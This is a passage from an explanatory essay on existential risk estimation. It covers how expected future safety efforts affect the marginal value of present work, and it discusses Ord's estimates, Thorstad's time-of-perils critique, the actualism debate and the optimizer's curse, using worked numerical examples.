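Even if forecasters overcame these problems and knew exactly how the risk would fall as effort rose, a donor or government would still have to decide how much to do. That decision depends on the marginal effect of the extra work, given all the effort others will make, and on the value of the future that work protects. The total risk isn't enough to settle it, because extra money might barely change a large risk, while a small one might be cheap to remove.

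### Total risk and the marginal effect

In an invented example, *E* is the total effort society makes over the century, with today's level continued throughout counting as 1, and

risk = (1/3) ÷ √*E*

If *E* stays at 1, the risk is 1/3. If it rises to 4, the risk is 1/6, so the example matches Ord's two figures. The marginal effect is the slope of this curve:

marginal effect = (1/6) ÷ *E*^(3/2)

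This is 1/6 per unit when *E* is 1, but only 1/48 per unit when *E* is 4. An extra hundredth of a unit would lower the risk by about 0.17 percentage points at today's effort, but by only about 0.02 points if others bring the total to 4. Their response halves the risk and makes extra work an eighth as effective.

A donor who knew only that the risk was 1 in 6 would be missing the most important fact, which is how much their contribution would reduce it. Suppose effort stays at 1 instead of growing to 4, and the technology turns out to be half as dangerous as people thought. The risk is again 1/6, but the marginal effect of effort is 1/12 per unit, four times what it is when effort grows to 4.

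Suppose more effort is worthwhile as long as each small addition lowers the risk by at least one percentage point per unit. Total effort should then rise to about 6.5 units, which leaves a risk of 13%. A donor who expects others to supply 1 unit should add 5.5, and one who expects them to supply 4 should still add 2.5.

The donor has to guess what others will do, and their average effort is a poor guide. If others are equally likely to supply 1 unit or 7, the donor's expected marginal effect is about 1/11 per unit, compared with 1/48 if others were certain to supply the average of 4. Almost all of the expected effect comes from the chance that others supply only 1 unit. An uncertain response is therefore a much weaker reason to hold back than a certain one of the same average size.

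The donor's contribution may also change what others give. If a new government grant leads a private funder to withdraw half that amount, the grant increases total funding by only half its value. If the grant attracts matching money, total funding rises by more than the grant itself.

### Early work that gains from later effort

The formula treats all effort as interchangeable, but some early work is worth more when much more effort will follow. Ord discussed this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), arguing that people are nearsighted about distant dangers. Someone who spends a decade on a specific danger may find that it was the wrong one, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought such research could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

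Ord expected other kinds of work to be more valuable if people did them early. One is working out which direction to take, because a wrong course wastes more effort the longer people follow it. Others are gaining skills or political influence, and recruiting. An hour spent building a movement early on might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to proceed in stages, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so many people joining late can't finish it quickly. Ord was least sure how much this last effect mattered.

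The invented example can show how later effort changes the choice. A donor can buy 1 unit of direct work or spend the same money on foundations, such as training and shared methods, that make all later effort 10% more productive. Today's level of effort supplies 1 unit in every row.

| Later effort by others | Risk without the donor | Reduction from direct work | Reduction from foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
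| 0 units | 33.3% | 9.8 points | 0 |
| 3 units | 16.7% | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 15 units | 8.3% | 0.25 points | 0.37 points |

Foundational work is useful only if others build on it. If others will do a great deal later, it becomes a better choice than reducing risk directly, although its value also eventually falls because so little risk is left to remove.

Work to bring the response forward also reduces risk more when the response is stronger, and it has no effect if no response is coming. In the earlier illustration where the hazard rate starts to fall only after 30 years, starting the fall one year sooner would lower the century's risk by about 0.22 percentage points. If the rate were going to fall twice as fast, starting one year sooner would lower the risk by 0.30 points.

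When a measure works only if enough people take part, news that others will probably act can be a reason to do more. Suppose a disease-monitoring network lowers the risk of a pandemic catastrophe from 8% to 5%, but only once ten regions have joined. A region that joins lowers the risk by 3 percentage points if exactly nine others join, and has no effect otherwise. If the chance that exactly nine others join rises from 2% to 40%, the expected benefit of joining rises from 0.06 to 1.2 percentage points.

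### Dangers that may arrive before the response

A response that takes decades to build is no help against a danger that arrives in ten years. Cotton-Barratt (2015) used this point in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* to argue for working on dangers that might come early, even if they probably won't.

The argument assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. The effect of each extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total, so an extra unit helps more if the danger comes early, because people will have done less work by then.

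Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival in the 50 years after that:

value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = (chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI) × (relevance of early-AI work ÷ relevance of late-AI work) × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)

Relevance measures how well today's work suits the problem people will eventually face. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed each ratio, and their median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, early AI was only about a fifth as likely as late AI, but work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable, mainly because late AI would leave time for ten times as much work.

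This calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a 1% increase in all the work done so far leads to 1% more work at every later date. Under that assumption, the deadline doesn't affect the result, and late-AI work is about one and a half times as valuable as early-AI work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models.

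The inputs are weak, since only five to eight people guessed each ratio. In the model without growth, combining the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The guesses are also old. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, and few people would now think AI so much less likely to arrive by then than later. If AI were equally likely to arrive in either period and the other medians still held, early-AI work would be 15 times as valuable.

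Ord added a note to his 2014 essay in which he accepts the argument as a major reason to do some direct research early, as a hedge. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for one person's plans. Some people can prepare for an early arrival while others do work that takes decades to produce results.

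The work expected later may also never happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably spend more now on the safety of AGI, meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's. It estimates that funding in the effective altruism movement, a major source of money for this work, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. One of the funders it describes as crucial is the FTX Foundation, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Anyone who had postponed a project because they expected that money would have lost the time they spent waiting as well as the funding.

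### Mistakes in using an expected response

Suppose a forecast puts the risk at 1 in 6, assuming 4 units of effort, one of them from a particular foundation. If the foundation finds the forecast reassuring and stops contributing, total effort falls to 3 units and the risk rises to 19%. To value its own work, the foundation should compare the risk with and without its unit, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. If it instead leaves its unit in the forecast and calculates the effect of adding another, it gets only 1.8 points.

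The error grows with the size of the contributor. In the example, removing 45% of the effort would raise the risk from 17% to 22%. The MacArthur Foundation withdrew that share of nuclear arms control funding.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) used asteroids to illustrate the same mistake. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be about 0%, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody needs to deflect them.

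A funder needs to know what would happen without its own contribution, which doesn't require imagining a world with no safety work. Rohin Shah's estimates for AI with and without longtermists' work had roughly this form. The reader's conclusion that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless is therefore too strong. The reader based it on the argument that AI has no clear baseline without mitigation, because companies make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development.

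People can also count future responses twice. Someone who learns about sleepwalk bias might halve Ord's risk estimate from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12, even though Ord had already allowed for people's efforts to reduce the risk.

Another mistake is to compare an estimate that includes a response with one that doesn't. In this invented case, each risk falls with the square root of effort, as before, but others will increase their effort ninefold on risk A and fourfold on risk B.

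| | Risk at today's effort | Risk with the expected response | Marginal effect after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 12% | 4% | 0.22 points per unit |
| Risk B | 6% | 3% | 0.38 points per unit |

B is a smaller risk than A on either basis, but if A's forecaster publishes 4% and B's publishes 6%, readers will think B is larger. A donor should still choose B, because an extra unit of work there achieves more. Putting both estimates on the same basis shows which risk is larger, but not where extra work would reduce risk the most.

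Donors can also all rely on one another, even when nobody is selfish. Suppose ten donors all want total effort to reach 6.5 units, and it is now 1. If each believes the other nine will fill the gap, nobody gives anything and the risk stays at 33% instead of falling to 13%. If each expects the others to do nothing, each fills the whole gap and total effort reaches 56 units. Better forecasts of the danger wouldn't help with either problem. The donors need to share their plans so that each can give 0.55 units.

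### Professor Procrastinate

A donor can treat other people's effort as a fact to predict, but it is stranger for a society to treat its own effort that way. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who receives a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that savings or home repairs would be better, but says he is only making a prediction. White thinks he is failing to take responsibility, because he is speculating about a choice that is his to make. A government that announced it would probably neglect pandemics would be open to the same criticism.

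Philosophers usually discuss the problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in an influential 1986 paper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*), a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no job. The professor is able to write it but, after agreeing, would freely choose not to.

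Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because what would actually happen after declining is better than what would happen after agreeing. Possibilists say the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action the professor could take.

The obvious problem with possibilism is that a professor who follows it by agreeing to write the review, but then doesn't write it, brings about the worst outcome. A friend who knew the professor well would advise declining. Possibilists can accept that this is the best advice and still hold that the professor has a duty to agree and write the review. They object that actualism lets people escape their duties by having bad characters. Actualism can even imply that a murderer ought to kill one person today, if the murderer would otherwise freely choose to kill ten tomorrow.

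Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they held that the professor ought to decline and also ought to agree and then write, although nobody can do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their explanation of why the professor can still do everything required. If the professor agreed and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that agreeing leads to no review, so the reason for declining would disappear. Another post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes their view that the right set of options to compare depends on the question someone is asking.

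A society faces a similar choice when it decides whether to build a technology that is safe only with strict controls. Building it and enforcing the controls would be best, not building it would be second best, and building it but neglecting the controls would be disastrous. If the society would neglect the controls, an actualist would advise against building the technology, while a possibilist would still advise building it and enforcing them. Ord's 1 in 6 estimate depends on what people would actually do, so it is the sort of figure an actualist needs, whereas a possibilist would want to know how low the risk could be if people did their best.

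White takes a position between ignoring predictions about oneself and treating them like any other fact. A prediction can't settle the choice someone is making now. If you get up because you thought you would probably stay in bed, the prediction was wrong and no longer gives you a reason to get up. Some philosophers go further, saying that people can't rationally assign probabilities to their own options while deciding. Hájek (2016) rejects that claim in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, but White's narrower point doesn't depend on the dispute.

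Predictions about one's own later choices are different. Someone who expects to say something cruel if they call their mother may be right not to call, although they could call and be kind. But White thinks people shouldn't use their own expected failings to gain something that a better person would have to give up. By that standard, a government that expects public interest in pandemics to fade may set up a fund that later governments would find hard to raid, but it shouldn't cut preparedness spending to pay for a popular tax reduction on the grounds that its successors would have cut that spending anyway.

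In the philosopher Jacob Ross's version of the middle position, people should always do the best they can at the time, taking as fixed only what isn't up to them then. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which view is right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ross's view fits a society quite well, though. This year's budget is up to the present government, so it should treat the budget as a choice. It has to predict the budgets of 2080, which later governments will set, taking into account how the treaties and institutions it leaves behind will influence them.

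### How large the correction is beside other errors

Ord's allowance for a future response changes his estimate by about a factor of two, while he thinks each of his figures could be off by a factor of three. If errors of these sizes were independent, they would typically combine to a factor of about 3.7, so removing the uncertainty about the response would only reduce the error to a factor of three. The correction is worth making for someone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

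The response matters more to someone deciding what to do. In the invented example, overstating the danger threefold makes extra work look three times as useful as it is. Assuming that effort will stay at 1 when it will rise to 4 makes extra work look eight times as useful as it is.

Other errors may be far larger than a factor of three. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers mentioned some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Specialists might be less easily swayed than the public, but few have ever checked an estimate of this kind against a result.

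titotal also points out that good data on a danger don't remove the uncertainty about how people will respond to it. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect one. The response is therefore partly a source of the larger errors, as well as a correction to make once they are known.

A separate argument, published in June 2026, concerns how people choose which dangers to worry about. When someone estimates many uncertain quantities and picks the largest, they are likely to pick one they overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. A simulation applied it to 100 imaginary dangers. The true probabilities followed a power law, in which dangers ten times as likely are a tenth as common, and the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The danger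 with the highest estimate typically looked about 60,000 times as likely as it was.

The size of this effect depends enormously on the size of the errors. Because small dangers outnumber large ones under the power law, a high estimate is more likely to be an inflated small danger than an accurate large one. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and *F* is the typical error factor, the median overstatement is

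overstatement = e^((ln *F*)²)

as long as the estimate is well above the smallest probability the model allows.

| Typical error in an estimate (*F*) | Median overstatement |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.6 times |
| Factor of 3 | 3.3 times |
| Factor of 10 | 200 times |

If Ord's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, as he suggests, this model would reduce a 10% risk to about 3%. Reducing a risk by a factor of several thousand would require far larger errors than he suggests. In the simulation, the errors were so large that the estimates contained almost no information, and the danger that looked most likely was usually an ordinary one with a probability of less than one in a million.

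The power law is the weakest assumption. It fits many distributions within a single category, such as the sizes of earthquakes or the death tolls of wars, but nobody has data on how the probability of extinction varies between categories. Errors that raise every estimate together matter less because they don't change the ranking. If chance decided the ranking, different groups should name different dangers, but AI, pandemics and nuclear war keep appearing near the top. This is only modest evidence against the curse, because the groups read each other's work and may share its mistakes.

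The curse also inflates estimates more for dangers that people know little about. In another simulation, estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for half of the dangers and by a factor of 100 for the other half. The top-ranked danger in the more uncertain half looked 175 times as likely as the top-ranked one in the other half, but was actually a quarter as likely. Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and estimates for AI are probably more uncertain. This is a good reason to doubt the size of that ratio, but it doesn't show that nuclear war is the greater danger.

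Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities for AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, but AI that escapes human control has no close precedent. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates at least 100 times lower.

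A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare dangers for an entire career without anyone detecting it from the scores.

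They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess is not such a reason. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would raise it, and governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. That principle is reasonable for laws that limit what people may build, but it has less force against public spending on research or monitoring, which doesn't restrict anyone in the same way.

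Their argument also weakens estimates of a risk's level more than it weakens comparisons made by the same person. If Ord's judgement inflates everything tenfold, his 1 in 3 and 1 in 6 are both wrong, but the response still halves the risk. A government could use that ratio to judge whether mitigation works, but not how much to spend on it, because the reduction in percentage points is also inflated tenfold. Policies that are worthwhile even at negligible risk avoid this difficulty, but a government that adopted only those would reject expensive precautions even when the risk was high enough to justify them.

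## How expected future safety changes the value of reducing risk now

Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is far more valuable if humanity would then last for millennia than if another disaster would soon follow. The value of present work therefore depends on how safe later centuries will be, which depends in turn on how much effort later generations make to reduce risk.

### A constant risk in every century

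In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad starts from a simple model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. Every century that people get through has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, after which nothing has value. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

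This comes to 5*v* if the risk is 1 in 6, and 999*v* if it is 0.1%. Now suppose people could remove all of this century's risk but couldn't change the risk in any later century.

1. If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Getting through is therefore worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.
2. Removing the risk raises the chance of getting through from 1 − *r* to 1, an increase of *r*.
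3. The gain is *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*.

If every century carries the same existential risk *r*, and each century survived is worth *v*, then eliminating this century's risk adds *v* to the expected value of the future, whatever *r* is. A larger *r* means more risk to remove now but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the expected value from 4*v* to 4.5*v*. Halving it from 2% to 1% also adds 0.5*v*, raising the value from 49*v* to 49.5*v*.

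A cut of one percentage point, by contrast, is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%. Thorstad concludes that people who defend work on existential risk by arguing that the risk is very high may be weakening their own case.

Reducing risk still has value in the model, since *v* represents a century of life for billions of people. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. Some of the work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and the argument doesn't rule out that justification.

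The limit of *v* also assumes that later centuries are no better than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, removing a risk of 1 in 6 is worth 6*v*. If it grows with the square of that number, removing the risk is worth 66*v*. Growth raises this value much more when the constant risk is low. At 0.2% a century, the same two assumptions give 500*v* and about 500,000*v*.

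### A safer future after this century

Suppose instead that the risk is *r* this century and *q* in every later one. Getting through this century is then worth *v*/*q*, and removing its risk is worth

*v* × *r*/*q*

If the risk this century is 1 in 6 and the risk in each later century is 0.1%, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v* and eliminating this century's risk is worth about 167*v*. This century's risk is the same as before, so the whole increase comes from the lower risk in later centuries.

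An expected response therefore lowers the marginal effect of present work, but it may also raise the value of what that work protects. The table below uses the earlier example in which the risk this century is 1/3 divided by the square root of effort.

| Effort this century | Risk in each later century | Fall in risk from an extra unit | Value of getting through | Value of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
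| 1 unit | 1 in 3 | 16.7 points | 3*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 4 units | 1 in 6 | 2.1 points | 6*v* | 0.13*v* |
| 4 units | 0.1% | 2.1 points | 1,000*v* | 21*v* |

In the second row, the response makes extra work about a quarter as valuable as in the first. In the third row, extra work reduces risk by only an eighth as much as in the first, but it is about 40 times as valuable. If the response brings the later risk below about 4% a century, it raises the value of extra work.

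The same assumption can change how much a real policy appears to cost per year of life saved. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, assuming that without a catastrophe Earth would have a population of ten billion for another million years. At their highest risk estimate, about a 2% chance of catastrophe per century, each year of life saved costs about 13 cents. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) recalculates this cost for a programme that reduces risk only in this century, with total existential risk at 20% in every century. The cost rises to $250, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, it would be about $1.25.

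### The time of perils and existential security

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall and stay low if humanity survives the dangerous period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that some civilisations learn to limit their technology in time and others perish.

The hypothesis makes present work enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is also short. This table shows the value of removing all of this century's risk, calculated with Thorstad's formula and Ord's 1 in 6 estimate.

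| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17*v* | 167*v* | 1,667*v* |
| 5 | 8.6*v* | 81*v* | 804*v* |
| 20 | 1.5*v* | 6.2*v* | 53*v* |
| 50 | 1.0*v* | 1.0*v* | 1.2*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of a long life afterwards and should spend heavily on surviving. The second has almost no chance and would do better to enjoy the time left.

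Ord calls the safe state existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The time of perils hypothesis predicts that humanity will reach this state if it survives, whereas Ord presents it as a goal. A low but constant risk isn't enough. According to the passages collected in *What is existential security*, at a risk of 1% per century humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%.

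Both paths begin with the same risk, but the constant path is worth 99*v* and the falling path is worth about 4.5 million *v*. The second value assumes that people can live on Earth for another 500 million years, the figure Tarsney (2020) uses in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*.

### Thorstad's doubts about the routes to safety

People who think existential risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that later technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

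Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad finds this too vague, and tests it by considering particular virtues. A perfectly united world would count the benefits of safety to everyone instead of to one country. But that would make safety at most twenty times as important for a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as important for India and China, which each have more than 15%. More patient governments would also help, though voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

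Thorstad says that some of the best arguments for the hypothesis come from economic models in which people eventually spend more on safety as they grow richer, but has three objections to Aschenbrenner's original version. First, the danger in that model comes from consumption, while most of the risk from AI and engineered pandemics comes from technology. Second, safety research can itself be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids because someone could use them to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Third, like Shulman, Thorstad doubts that real societies would spend the ideal amount on safety. The 2024 version, in which the danger comes from technology, partly answers the first objection but not the other two.

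Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 this century, so removing them would hardly change the total existential risk. A colony on Mars might not escape a hostile AI or an engineered disease that had already overcome everyone on Earth. Colonies light years apart would have more warning, but people won't build them for many centuries, and the table shows how much a long wait matters.

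In a footnote, Thorstad leaves aside a fourth route, in which advanced AI lets a single authority manage every other risk. Some readers of a summary by Riley Harris objected that this is the main reason many people believe in the time of perils. Another reader replied that nobody has shown that AI would permanently reduce all risks to almost nothing. An AI that permanently cut the risk from 20% to 10% a century would raise the value of the future only from 4*v* to 9*v*.

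The omission limits what the paper can establish. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) called the hypothesis "probably false", while the 2023 paper finds the three arguments it examines inconclusive. The later wording fits the evidence better, because rejecting three arguments for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Relying on every later generation

An estimate of what humanity stands to lose depends partly on how later generations will behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because people could live on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad replies that this assumes people today can reduce the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average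 less than about 2 in a million per century, which is roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

Occasional lapses in future safety can remove most of the value of reducing risk now. In the earlier example, removing this century's risk was worth 167*v* because every later century had a risk of 0.1%. If the risk returns to 1 in 6 in one later century out of every hundred, the value falls to about 65*v*. With one such century in every ten, it falls to 9.5*v*.

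Thorstad calls this an intergenerational coordination problem and doubts that people can easily solve it. Each generation bears the burden of its own precautions but only a tiny part of the loss from extinction, which falls mostly on people not yet born. People are often impatient and only somewhat altruistic. The present generation also can't punish a later one for neglecting its share.

Later generations will also decide how many children to have. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually average 1.66 births each. If that happened, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That is two or three centuries' worth of people at the ten billion per century that MacAskill and others assume, so lowering the risk in distant centuries would add little. A projection that long could easily be wrong, but assuming the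 population will stay at ten billion is also a guess about other people's choices.

### Whether constant risk is realistic

Keeping the risk at 1 in 6 for ever is an extreme assumption too, because it gives humanity about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, makes the same objection to the 0.1% annual risk of extinction in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The post treats the first figure as plausible and the second as far too low.

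One reason is that a constant rate treats transition risks, such as the development of superintelligent AI, as if they came back every century, even after people have survived them. Another is that nobody knows the true rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern figure is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 more years on average at the Stern rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, but the average of the two rates gives only about 1,800.

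A commenter on Harris's summary asked what could keep the risk at 10% a century indefinitely. The commenter argued that once people had invented everything they could, they could build defences against the technologies they had. The risk would then stay high only if some threat had no affordable defence, and the commenter put the chance of that at about 20%.

These are good reasons not to treat a constant 1 in 6 as a forecast. But they don't establish the time of perils hypothesis, because present work would be worth about as much if the risk moved up and down around 1 in 6 as if it stayed constant. Present work is worth hundreds of *v* only if the risk soon falls a long way and stays down.

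### A small chance of lasting safety

Several critics reply that the fall in risk doesn't need to be likely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that people should give a non-trivial probability to a future in which the risk per century is close to zero. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell holds that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high.

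To test this, let *p* be the chance that the risk falls to *q* for good after this century, and suppose that it otherwise stays at 1 in 6. Removing this century's risk is then worth

*p* × *v*/(6*q*) + (1 − *p*) × *v*

| Chance of lasting safety (*p*) | Value if the later risk is 0.1% | Value if the later risk is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.6*v* | 16,700*v* |
| 1% | 2.7*v* | 1,670*v* |
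| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0*v* | 2.7*v* |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1.0*v* | 1.0*v* |

The safe future contributes most of the expected value whenever its probability is more than about six times its risk per century. A 1% chance of a future with a 0.1% risk per century meets this condition, but it makes present work less than three times as valuable as it would be with no chance of safety. If the risk in that future is one in a million per century, the same 1% chance makes present work more than 1,600 times as valuable. The reply is therefore right that a modest probability of safety can account for most of the expected value, but whether the result is astronomical depends on how low the risk is in the safe future.

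Thorstad answers in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, that the 1% probability needs an argument. The versions of the hypothesis that give enormous values combine four claims: that risk is now 10–20% a century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks it isn't obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10¹⁵.

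Yetter-Chappell replied in a comment on the post that the 1% was only an illustration. The point was that calling the evidence inconclusive doesn't justify ignoring the hypothesis, and the 2023 paper had not argued that the hypothesis was negligibly likely.

A probability as low as 1 in 10¹⁵ is hard to defend. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate already accepts the first of the four claims, and the other three are closely related. For example, if people ran out of dangerous things to invent, the risk might fall a long way and stay low. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author told a commenter that this was only a subjective judgement.

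Thorstad's point about using the same reply repeatedly is stronger. Someone might assign a 1% probability each to lasting safety, a huge future population, and the moral theory that makes both matter. If these are independent, the probability that all three hold is one in a million. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from models in which the effects of present actions fade over time. In these models, the case for focusing on the far future looks robust if people simply maximise expected value, but under some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

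### Work that helps bring safety about

So far the probability of lasting safety has been fixed, but present work might raise it. Suppose the chance is 10% and the later risk would be 0.1% a century. Raising that chance by one percentage point is worth

5/6 × 0.01 × (999*v* − 5*v*) ≈ 8.3*v*

The 5/6 is the chance of surviving this century, and the figures in brackets are the values of a safe future and a dangerous one. Halving this century's risk would be worth about 8.8*v*, only slightly more.

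Ord gives several examples of work whose benefits could carry over to later generations, including research on how to manage existential risks, institutions that investigate them, and efforts to make societies more patient and prudent. Later generations might therefore reduce risk further each century without working any harder.

Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still matter in the distant future. In the constant-risk model, an institution that removed all risk for ten centuries and then disappeared would be worth only 10*v*. Even permanent reductions have to be very large to add much value. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century is worth about 0.6*v*, while cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*.

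Ord's proposal doesn't require any one institution to last that long, provided each generation leaves the next better able to deal with new dangers. That is easier than controlling the distant future directly, but it still depends on later generations continuing the work. Thorstad also asks what means people may use to bind descendants who had no say. Unchangeable rules might keep the risk of extinction low, but if they were bad enough, they would create a permanent dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.
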